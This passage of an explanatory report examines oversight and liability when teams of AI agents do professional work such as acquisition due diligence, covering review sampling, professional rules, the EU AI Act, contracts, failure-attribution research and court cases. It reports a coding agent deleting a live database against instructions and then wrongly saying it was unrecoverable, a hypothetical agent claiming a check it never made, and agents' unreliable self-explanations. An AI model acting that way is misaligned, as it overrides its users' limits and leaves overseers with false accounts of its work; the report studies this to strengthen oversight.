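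The firm keeps the price under full review because it will never see enough deals to justify anything less. Twelve deals without a serious pricing error would rule out only an error rate above 22%, and even 100 would not rule out a rate of 3%. Contracts accumulate much faster. After five deals, the firm will have read 300 unflagged contracts, and if none contained an overlooked clause, it can rule out a rate above about 1%. The limit is somewhat higher if contracts from the same deal share the same faults.

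The firm should return to the larger samples whenever the model or the agents' instructions change, and for its first deal in a new industry. If a sampled contract contains a serious clause that both models missed, a lawyer should read all the contracts of that type before the report goes out. Correcting only the error found in the sample would leave any similar errors in the report.

The hardest decision is whether to read the remaining 475 contracts. Even if the sample of 60 is clean, as many as 24 of the 535 could contain something that both models overlooked. Reading the rest would take about 158 hours and cost about $63,000 at $400 an hour. If a missed contract would cost the client $1 million and a lawyer would notice the problem 60% of the time, reading the rest is worth the expense when the chance that it includes such a contract is above about 11%.

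A sample of 60 cannot show whether the chance is 5% or 20%. The partner knows the industry, and the client knows how large a surprise it could handle, so they should decide together before signing. Whatever they choose, the memorandum should list the contracts that no person has read.

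## Assigning responsibility before the work begins

If one of the 475 unread contracts later costs the client money, someone will have to answer for the decision not to read it. The professions had mostly settled who that should be before AI agents existed. Whoever signs the work is responsible for it, regardless of who or what prepared it.

### The person who signs

The American Bar Association applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. Lawyers also need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can do. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task.

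One of the opinion's examples closely resembles the acquisition. A lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. Twenty accurate summaries would be weak evidence that the tool is reliable, though a lawyer might feel safe after seeing them.

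In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield on the understanding that named solicitors would be responsible for everything its system produced. Moving from checking every output to checking a sample therefore doesn't reduce their responsibility.

Auditors have the most detailed rules. In the UK, one person signs the audit report in their own name, and the auditing standard ISA (UK) 220 makes that person responsible for the quality of the whole engagement. The US audit regulator's standard AS 1201 gives the engagement partner similar responsibility, including for supervising the team. A companion standard, AS 1215, requires records that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow. None of these rules bind the partner on a due-diligence report, which isn't an audit, but the AS 1215 requirement is a good test of the agents' records.

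Firms with such a rule may still not know whether their tools work. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council reported that the six largest audit firms didn't formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the patient's care. Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use.

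Engineers have a stricter version of the rule. The US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans prepared outside their direction and control. Its ethics board applied this rule in Case 24-02, in which an engineer used AI for a report and for design documents. The engineer checked the report against the literature but gave the designs only a high-level review, and the designs had wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the designs. Signing is therefore improper if the engineer didn't direct the work closely enough, even if the engineer is willing to take the blame for it.

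Banks divide the duty among several people. Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that banks are adapting their existing controls on financial models to generative and agentic AI. These controls have three "lines of defence". The business unit that uses a model manages its risks, a separate risk team challenges it, and internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. In its statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the overall framework and people independent of a model's developers to validate the model.

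The banks' approach seems to suit a team of agents better than relying on the signature alone. A partner can judge whether a lease is a problem, but probably can't tell whether last week's software update made the document reader drop footnotes. Somebody else has to test for that, and it shouldn't be the person who installed the update.

### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act also divides the duty between provider and deployer, although its oversight rules cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify ones for the deployer to put in place. These safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

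The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. On automation bias, the Article requires only that the system allow them to "remain aware" of the tendency. Awareness is a weak safeguard because clinicians may still accept a wrong recommendation even when they trust it less.

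*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

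The duty to keep logs applies only to logs under the deployer's control. A firm whose agents run on the provider's servers may control very few logs. Six months is also a short time to keep logs of work on an acquisition, because buyers often have a year or more after closing to claim against the seller and may not discover a missing contract until then.

Together the two Articles cover all four of Passi and Singh's components of oversight. Neither mentions time, though "support" might include it, and neither requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The only number they give is in the rule on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

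### Which analysis counts as high-risk

Analysis of a company is usually not classed as high-risk, though analysis of a person may well be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and several of those uses concern only "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. A system that judges a company's creditworthiness from its accounts is therefore not high-risk, and according to the draft, this is true even if the system also assesses an owner who is guaranteeing the company's loan.

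How an AI system for legal work is classified depends on whom the work is for. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) notes that the draft leaves systems used by lawyers out of the court category, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. For courts, the European Commission gives examples that distinguish organising evidence from evaluating it.

| Work done with AI | High-risk? | Reason |
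|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a company's contracts and accounts | No | It assesses a company |
| Scoring an individual's credit | Yes | The Act lists it, except for detecting fraud |
| Pricing an individual's life or health insurance | Yes | The Act lists it |
| Selecting precedents for a judge from the facts of a case | Yes | It helps to apply the law to those facts |
| Building a timeline from the evidence for a judge | No | It organises the evidence without drawing conclusions |
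| Legal research for a private client | Not under the court category | The lawyer doesn't act for a court |
| Diagnosing patients | Often | Many such systems are medical devices that need outside assessment |
| Ranking a company's staff to decide who keeps a job | Probably | The Act lists decisions about working relationships |

The last row could affect the acquisition. If the client asks which of the software company's engineers it should keep, and the partner has the agents score them from performance reviews in the data room, the agents would be evaluating people. The firm might then be using a high-risk system even though it didn't buy one.

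Under the Commission's draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to approve the output. A system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may qualify for an exemption, unless it profiles people. Splitting the work among agents doesn't avoid the label either, because the draft treats agents as a single system if their linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. An agent that only extracts dates from staff files could be exempt by itself but lose the exemption as part of a group of agents that ranks the staff.

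The firm could even legally become the provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, details what the original provider must then do for the new one: hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm should check its contract for that restriction before giving the agents access to staff files.

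The draft guidelines aren't binding, as Cuatrecasas points out, and the Commission took comments on them until June 23, 2026. They may also be hard to apply in borderline cases. Under the draft, for instance, sole traders count as natural persons, but scoring the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone doesn't count as evaluating a natural person.

### When the EU rules start

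Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and court work, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities were among the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

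Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Teams of agents may not keep this exemption for long because firms often replace the underlying models, but the amendment doesn't say whether a new model counts as a significant change.

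If the due-diligence firm operates in the EU, it already has a duty concerning staff training. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. A suitable course would probably satisfy this duty, even if reviewers caught no more errors after taking it.

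### Singapore and the American states

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks, limit what the agents can access, and define the points at which a person must give approval. It also covers technical testing and user training. Unlike the EU's oversight rules, it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses, so it covers work on an ordinary company acquisition. Its section on accountability separates the duties of an organisation's leaders, the team that builds or configures the agents, and the people who use them.

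State laws in the US are narrower, but some are already in force. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm wasn't foreseeable. Similarly, blaming generative AI is no defence under Utah's consumer protection laws.

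Under these two laws, a firm can't plan on treating its agents as a separate party, though the laws don't specify how to supervise them.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that many oversight rules do more harm than good. Green says that people mostly can't do what the rules require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for its biases, and that the rules make faulty systems look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to justify. When something goes wrong, the person assigned to oversee the system can get the blame.

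Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first criticism, including the tests with dangerous commands and faulty draft messages. The second also has some support. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on the institute's podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A client who reads that "our partners review all AI output" may therefore be less careful than one who reads nothing about review.

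Green's proposal would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to show, with evidence, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

A duty to oversee can come with conditions that make it possible to perform. Laux describes the usual alternative, in which an organisation gives its overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box for having instructed them. The organisation would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions work. Laux admits that such testing is slow and costly, and that checklists are cheaper and easier to scale.

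The burden looks manageable for the due-diligence firm, because it can plant errors in old deals and measure what its reviewers catch. The firm must also give them enough time. The plan for the acquisition requires about 42 hours of human review, but a reviewer who gets the report two working days before signing has perhaps 16. Reviewers also need the authority to delay a deal that everyone else wants to finish, even if they find a problem on the last evening.

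This reply works only if the firm is prepared to act on a bad result. If reviewers catch 20% of the planted omissions, and more time or training doesn't help, then Green is right about that step, and the reviewer's name on it mainly protects the firm. The firm should decide in advance what catch rate would make it stop using the agents for that step, because it will be tempted to lower the standard once it has bought the system.

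Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't escape by going elsewhere. A company buying another company can choose its advisers and negotiate terms, so it needs less protection. But it can't see how carefully anyone read the report unless the advisory firm tells it.

### Sharing the duty with the builder

Passi and Singh share much of Green's concern, but they conclude that builders and deployers should be jointly responsible for oversight, so that it doesn't rest on whoever is using the agents. In their terms, builders decide whether anyone can inspect and steer the work, and deployers decide whether anyone has the time and authority to do so.

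They ask builders for interfaces that let a user click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Builders should also explain what each setting does and when to use it. What the system shows should depend on the user and the task. An expert doing high-stakes work may need the detailed trace, while a novice may do better with alerts and a summary.

Passi and Singh advise deployers to appoint a responsible person, count review as part of someone's job instead of adding it to a full workload, and identify the expertise needed to judge the agents' method. They also advise defining in advance what counts as an incident. Their definition includes failures that break nothing visible, such as departing from the method or using a tool without permission, so it would cover the fruit-fly shortcut.

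When two parties share a duty, each may assume the other is doing it. The provider may expect the firm to test the document reader on bad scans, while the firm assumes the provider did so before selling it. Builders also have a commercial reason to leave work to the customer, because agents sell partly by being seamless, and the deliberate friction Passi and Singh want would make them less so. Sharing therefore seems workable only if each task has one owner and the professional who signs still answers to the client for the whole.

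### Contracts decide who pays

The person with the duty to prevent an error often isn't the one who pays for it. Contracts can move most of the cost to someone else, usually long before anyone knows what the error will be.

Suppose the client overpays by $16 million because of the wrong revenue figure. The firm's agreement with the client caps its liability at $5 million. The provider's agreement with the firm caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, which are $200,000. The firm has insurance that pays everything above the first $300,000 of its own loss. If the client proves its whole claim and the firm proves that the provider was at fault, the money divides as follows:

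| Who bears the loss | If the firm's insurance pays | If the insurance excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Client | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Firm | $0.3 million | $4.8 million |
| Firm's insurer | $4.5 million | Nothing |
| Provider | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |

The provider pays 1.25% of the loss in either case. The figures are invented, but software contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees. Providers have a fair argument for the cap, because they can't tell whether a customer is using a $200,000 service to sort old leases or to price an $80 million company.

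Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice on that agreement. A US law firm could therefore owe the client the full $16 million but recover only $200,000 from the provider.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, but only those it specifies. Large AI providers commonly indemnify customers against copyright claims over a model's output. This is useful to a publisher, but it doesn't help a firm whose client relied on a wrong revenue figure. The firm could ask for an indemnity against specific failures within the provider's control, such as changing the model without notice or losing the trace.

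Insurance cover for AI-related claims is becoming less certain. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Some policies may not contain such exclusions, but the second column of the table shows why a partner should check at the next renewal. Solicitors in England have some protection, because the compulsory part of their cover must meet minimum terms that restrict what an insurer can exclude.

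Access to records may be worth more to the firm than a higher cap. Doubling the provider's cap would bring in another $200,000, but without the trace the firm may be unable to show whose error it was, and so recover nothing. Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt a system only if the terms guarantee access to incident records, independent assessment, and clear rules on retention and disclosure, so that deployers don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill afterwards. For the acquisition, the contract could require the provider to keep full traces for as long as the client can bring a claim, and to deliver them within a few days of a request. It should also require notice before any change of model. The drawback of long retention is that someone has to keep the traces secure, since they contain the seller's confidential documents.

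### Five roles in the acquisition

Writing down duties is easier than proving that people can carry them out. An article from IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals, reports two gaps among organisations preparing for the EU rules. Most have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no approved note explaining why, and many offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone had the training or the power to stop a run.

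The table below lists each party's duty in the acquisition, the power it needs and the record that would show it did the job. The system owner is the person inside the firm who configures the agents and maintains them between deals.

| Role | Duty | Power needed | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Explain known failures; make the agents' steps traceable; give notice of changes | Control over the design and the release of new versions | Version history, test results and dated notices to the firm |
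| Deploying firm | Decide what to delegate; fund the review; arrange insurance | Budget for review hours; a contractual right to the traces; freedom to stop using the system | Approved note on the legal classification; results from closed deals; hours planned and spent |
| System owner | Set the agents' access and stopping conditions; retest after every change | Authority to halt a run or withdraw access without the deal team's consent | Log of settings, changes and halts, with the retest results |
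| Reviewer | Check the assigned claims against the original documents; record doubts that remain | Access to the data room and the trace; protected time; a right to hold back the report | List of items checked and sources used; reasons for each change; results on planted errors |
| Responsible professional | Choose the method; settle questions of judgement; decide whether to adopt the report | Authority to order a rerun, delay the report or refuse to sign | Dated approvals with the evidence seen; notes made before reading the draft; the list of unread contracts given to the client |

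In a small firm, one person may hold two of these roles. The partner can also be the reviewer. It is riskier for the system owner to be the reviewer, because a person who spent a month configuring the contracts agent will be slow to conclude that it doesn't work. Banks separate the people who build a model from those who validate it for the same reason.

A partner whose fee depends on the deal closing stands to lose money by refusing to sign. The firm could pay the same fee whether or not the deal goes ahead, or let a second partner with no stake in the deal decide any dispute over holding back the report.

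Reviewers also need to record each check as they make it, because a list filled in from memory on the last evening looks the same as one kept during the work. Software can record when someone opened each source, which is better evidence, but it can't show that the person read it.

Before the first live deal, the firm can test the powers in the third column. The system owner halts a run midway, a reviewer holds back a finished report, and someone asks the provider for the complete trace of an old job. If the deal team restarts the halted run on its own, or the trace takes three weeks to arrive, the firm still has time to change the permissions or the contract.

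## Investigating an error and settling who answers for it

Suppose every check fails and the wrong revenue figure reaches the client, which buys the software company for $96 million. Four months later, the company's new finance director finds that revenue in the audited accounts is $20 million, not the $24 million in the memorandum, and calls the partner.

### The first day

The firm now has to preserve the evidence, stop people relying on the report, find the cause, look for the same fault in other deals, and correct the report and notify everyone affected. It should start them in that order, but they will overlap because a client may want answers within hours. In 2025, after a journalist sent Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations questions about errors in a Deloitte report, a deputy secretary emailed the firm asking for a response and an assurance by close of business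 that day.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because waiting can make that impossible. The provider's logs may expire, an agent may overwrite a working file, and the provider may retire the model. The system owner should switch off automatic deletion, copy the whole workspace and ask the provider in writing for its records. Any reruns should use the copy.

The copy should include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI investigators look for the cause of 220 failed runs. With the full trace, their standard method found the exact faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. The firm should also keep the software's error messages and a record of what each person saw before approving anything.

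The partner tells the client in writing to stop relying on the figure and asks who else has the report. After an acquisition, the bank that financed it may have a copy. Until the firm knows what went wrong, it should also have a person recompute revenue on every current deal, which takes about two hours per deal.

The client should hear about the error before the firm has found the cause. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) advises that lawyers must tell a current client about a material error. Solicitors in England must also be open with clients when things go wrong. The firm should also notify its insurer early, because many policies restrict cover if the firm reports a claim late or admits liability without the insurer's consent. The first message to the client should therefore give the facts and leave fault for later.

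### What counts as the cause

Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of failure attribution based on this idea. The test, Who&When, has 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step.

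By this definition, the failure in the acquisition lies with the document reader, which left out the footnote. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the step where that agent missed it, because the team could still have recovered until then. By their rule, the failure probably lies with the orchestrator, which received the invoice total of $20 million and kept the old figure. Many people would pick the accounts agent, which reported a comparison it hadn't made.

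Each answer suggests a different repair. The firm could make the document reader keep footnotes, let the accounts agent report an unreadable scan, or stop the orchestrator from closing an objection by itself. It should probably do all three, since the next error may start somewhere else.

Some failures have more than one cause. In the study of 95 failed runs described earlier, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34. The cause can also lie outside the agents. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets reviewers assign primary and contributing causes from a list that includes the environment, the evaluator and the governance of the system. For example, if a travel-booking agent makes a bad booking and nobody had given it the rule on accessibility, the fault may lie in the information it received.

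Experts don't fully agree on causes either. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### How often the methods find it

Zhang and colleagues tried three simple ways of using a language model to find an error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, judged it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved it and chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

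Better models haven't solved the problem by themselves. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. On the long runs, they identified the faulty step at most 12% of the time.

The best recent methods first work out how information moved between the steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a model to map which steps used which earlier results, mark steps that look wrong, and trace where each problem came from and what it affected. The model then tries to identify which correction would have rescued the run. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A web agent retrieved the right table at step 12, an assistant misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly picked step 16, because the missing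 film, *Demon Slayer*, was already in the table.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the wrong answer and looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress. The method doesn't require the right answer.

| Method | Failed runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
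|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Five 2026 models, asked directly | Who&When, long runs | 47–60% | 3–12% |
| Tracing back from the wrong answer | Who&When, long runs | 74% | 33% |
| Tracing back from the wrong answer | Who&When, short runs | 67% | 50% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all runs | 72% | 53% |
| DeFA | Runs with a planted error | 85% | 80% |

The last row is the least useful guide to a real investigation. Its runs come from Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each was made by inserting one controlled error into a successful run, and was kept if it then failed. A single planted error is probably easier to find than several natural ones. Even on these runs, DeFA named the right kind of error only 41% of the time.

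On all the Who&When runs, DeFA's guess was within three steps of the marked error 72% of the time, so a person could often find the error by reading the seven steps around the guess. In about two-thirds of the runs, which average about nine steps, those seven steps would be most of the log. The longest runs have about 130 steps, and a team of agents reading thousands of documents would take many more.

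A firm can therefore use these methods to decide where a person should start reading, but they are much too unreliable to settle who pays. The method in *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the step in an average of 45% of short runs and 21% of long ones, and the paper warns that relying on it without human oversight could lead people to misjudge responsibility. The tests also leave people out. If the partner approved the $24 million, a method that chooses only among agents will not identify the partner.

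### An answer that no agent wrote

Who&When's labels don't describe how some of its failures ended. Wang and colleagues noticed that several long runs ended with the same error message. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classes as unsafe, had rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

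The experts attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browsed the web. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong. But fixing it would not have stopped the crash, and someone who saw only the label wouldn't know that a crash had happened. A simple text search of the logs found all 26 crashes, so this result, unlike most of the study, doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement.

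It also makes the accuracy figures for long runs less reliable, because a method can score well by attributing the error to the web agent in a run that the software ended.

The due-diligence team could fail in the same way. If a contract about weapons parts triggers the filter while the orchestrator is combining the findings, badly written software might send out the latest draft as the finished memorandum. Before asking which agent made a mistake, an investigator should check that every agent finished its work and that the writer produced the text the client received. The check takes a few minutes and may show that the investigator should question whoever wrote the software.

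### Agents' explanations of what they did

Agents asked to explain an error may give false answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer who doubted a case supplied by ChatGPT asked the chatbot whether it was real. The reply was that it was real, but the case didn't exist.

An agent can be just as wrong about its own actions. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit apologised, offered a refund and began separating test databases from live ones. The case involved only one agent.

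*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' judgements about responsibility match their behaviour. Pairs of agents played a game in which each chose how much risk to take for a reward, and the average of their choices determined the result. They then divided the credit or blame. The study compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

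People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents did so less. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among the agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04 once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. The way an agent divided blame was therefore almost useless for judging how much it had taken its partner into account. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

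All the agents in the study ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and none was explaining an error in a document. The study is still a reason to treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check. If the accounts agent now says it couldn't read the scan, the investigator should open the scan and look for the failed attempt in the tool log.

### Testing the explanation and searching other deals

The firm can test a suspected cause by changing it. It restores a copy of the run, adds the missing footnote to the index, and lets the agents continue from there ten times. It also has them continue ten times without the footnote, because agents don't always repeat their mistakes. If revenue comes out right in nine of the corrected runs and two of the unchanged ones, the missing footnote was very probably a cause.

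Such a test requires the original model, which is another reason to secure it early. The test can check only causes that somebody has thought of. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator rerun the system, the investigator's accuracy in finding the faulty step rose only from 30% to 33%.

Next, the firm looks for other reports with the same fault. If the document reader began dropping footnotes after an update in March, every deal since March is suspect. The firm must search the sellers' original files instead of the agents' indexes. Software can compare the revenue in each old memorandum with the audited accounts and pass the mismatches to a person. The firm should also look for other checks that an agent recorded but never performed, since the accounts agent may have done the same with debts or cash.

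The corrected memorandum should list every conclusion that changed, including the largest customer's share of revenue and the price. The firm sends it to everyone who received the original, tells the provider about the error so that it can warn its other customers, and informs a regulator where the rules require it.

In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that most systems have no good way to turn the diagnosis of an error into a change in how the agents work together. There is some evidence that acting on a diagnosis can be worthwhile. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the agents' written instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual way of improving those instructions.

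### Deloitte and the invented references

The best-documented client case is the Deloitte report. In December 2024 the Australian department hired the firm to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, under a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The report came out on July 4, 2025. Critics pointed out errors in it that August, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The errors included citations of academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Paoli (2025) reports in *Fortune*.

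In a corrected version of the report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It apologised to the head of the department in a letter dated October 14 (Deloitte, 2025) and refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. There is no public evidence that a team of agents wrote any of the report.

The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed. An article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a critic who argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. Both may be right, because a recommendation can be sound even if its footnote is invented, but a reader who can't check the reasoning has no way to know whether it is. The partial refund roughly reflects that uncertainty, since the client kept the report and still paid most of the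 bill.

In 2026 other large accounting firms had similar trouble with their own publications. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after organisations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In July, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reported invented sources in PwC reports on the Middle East, including a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". Those PwC reports were marketing meant to attract consulting work, according to *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026). These cases embarrassed the firms but are weak evidence about client work, which firms may review more carefully.

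### Court sanctions

Courts have imposed many penalties for invented citations. In the early cases, which involved a single chatbot, lawyers and their firms paid the penalties.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented cases and standing by them after the other side couldn't find them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, eight of the nine cases cited in a filing didn't exist. The lawyer who drafted it with his firm's AI tool was fined $3,000 and removed from the case. Two colleagues who signed it without checking were fined $1,000 each.

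*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025, comes closest to a failed handoff between agents. A lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, who put it into a brief. Nobody checked the citations, and the second firm didn't know that AI had produced them. About nine of the 27 were wrong. The court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay $31,100 in total but treated the error as a collective failure and didn't penalise any individual lawyer. The tools weren't a team of agents, because they were separate products and people passed the text between them.

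In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't deterring lawyers from misusing AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case, although only one had used ChatGPT. The judge didn't sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had an AI policy and had acted reasonably, so a policy can protect a firm without protecting its staff.

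No published ruling yet seems to divide responsibility for an error by a team of agents in professional analysis. The citation cases are also easier to settle than the revenue error would be. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, and a court can punish a lawyer for the filing without working out how much the other side lost, whereas the client in the acquisition will have to prove a loss.

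### Legal routes to the $16 million

The rules differ by country, and a contract can change many of them. The client has several possible claims.

**Professional negligence.** The client must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and so caused a loss. The duty is easy to show because the client hired the firm. The case for breach also looks strong, because comparing revenue with the audited accounts is a quick, basic check and few experts would defend a price based on an unchecked figure. The firm's use of AI hardly matters here, since the same omission would be careless in a report written without AI.

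The loss is harder to prove. *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons*, an English case from 1995, also concerned bad advice on an acquisition. The court held that a client must prove it would have tried to negotiate better terms, and that there was a real chance the seller would have agreed. Damages depend on the size of that chance. If there was a 60% chance that the seller would have accepted $80 million, and the client would have paid the full price if the seller refused, the claim is worth 60% of the $16 million saving, or $9.6 million. The limit in the firm's contract would reduce that to $5 million.

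A claim over a missed clause in one of the 475 unread contracts would be weaker, because the client had agreed to a sample and the memorandum listed the contracts that nobody had read.

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. If a reviewer ticks "revenue checked" without opening the accounts, the client can claim against the firm without showing that its managers did anything wrong. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so this rule doesn't directly cover its mistakes. The client would have to identify a careless person or show that the firm was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system.

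A firm can't treat its AI agents as separate parties responsible for their own errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a single chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

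**Breach of contract.** Most professional firms promise reasonable care, so a contract claim raises the same argument about standards. But if the firm's agreement promised that a partner would compare revenue with the audited accounts, the client only has to show that no partner did. A firm should therefore be careful about promising that people will review "all" of the agents' work. Deloitte also made its refund under the contract, by repaying the final instalment.

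**Claims against the provider.** The firm can claim up to $200,000 under its contract with the provider. The client has no such contract. It could try to sue the provider for negligence, but many legal systems restrict such claims when the only harm is lost money. The provider would also argue that the firm was supposed to check the output.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some victims of faulty AI. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

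The directive doesn't help the buyer of the software company. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that isn't used purely for professional purposes, so a purely financial loss doesn't qualify. A patient injured because diagnostic software missed a tumour might have a claim. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

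### How jurors judge a professional who disagreed with AI

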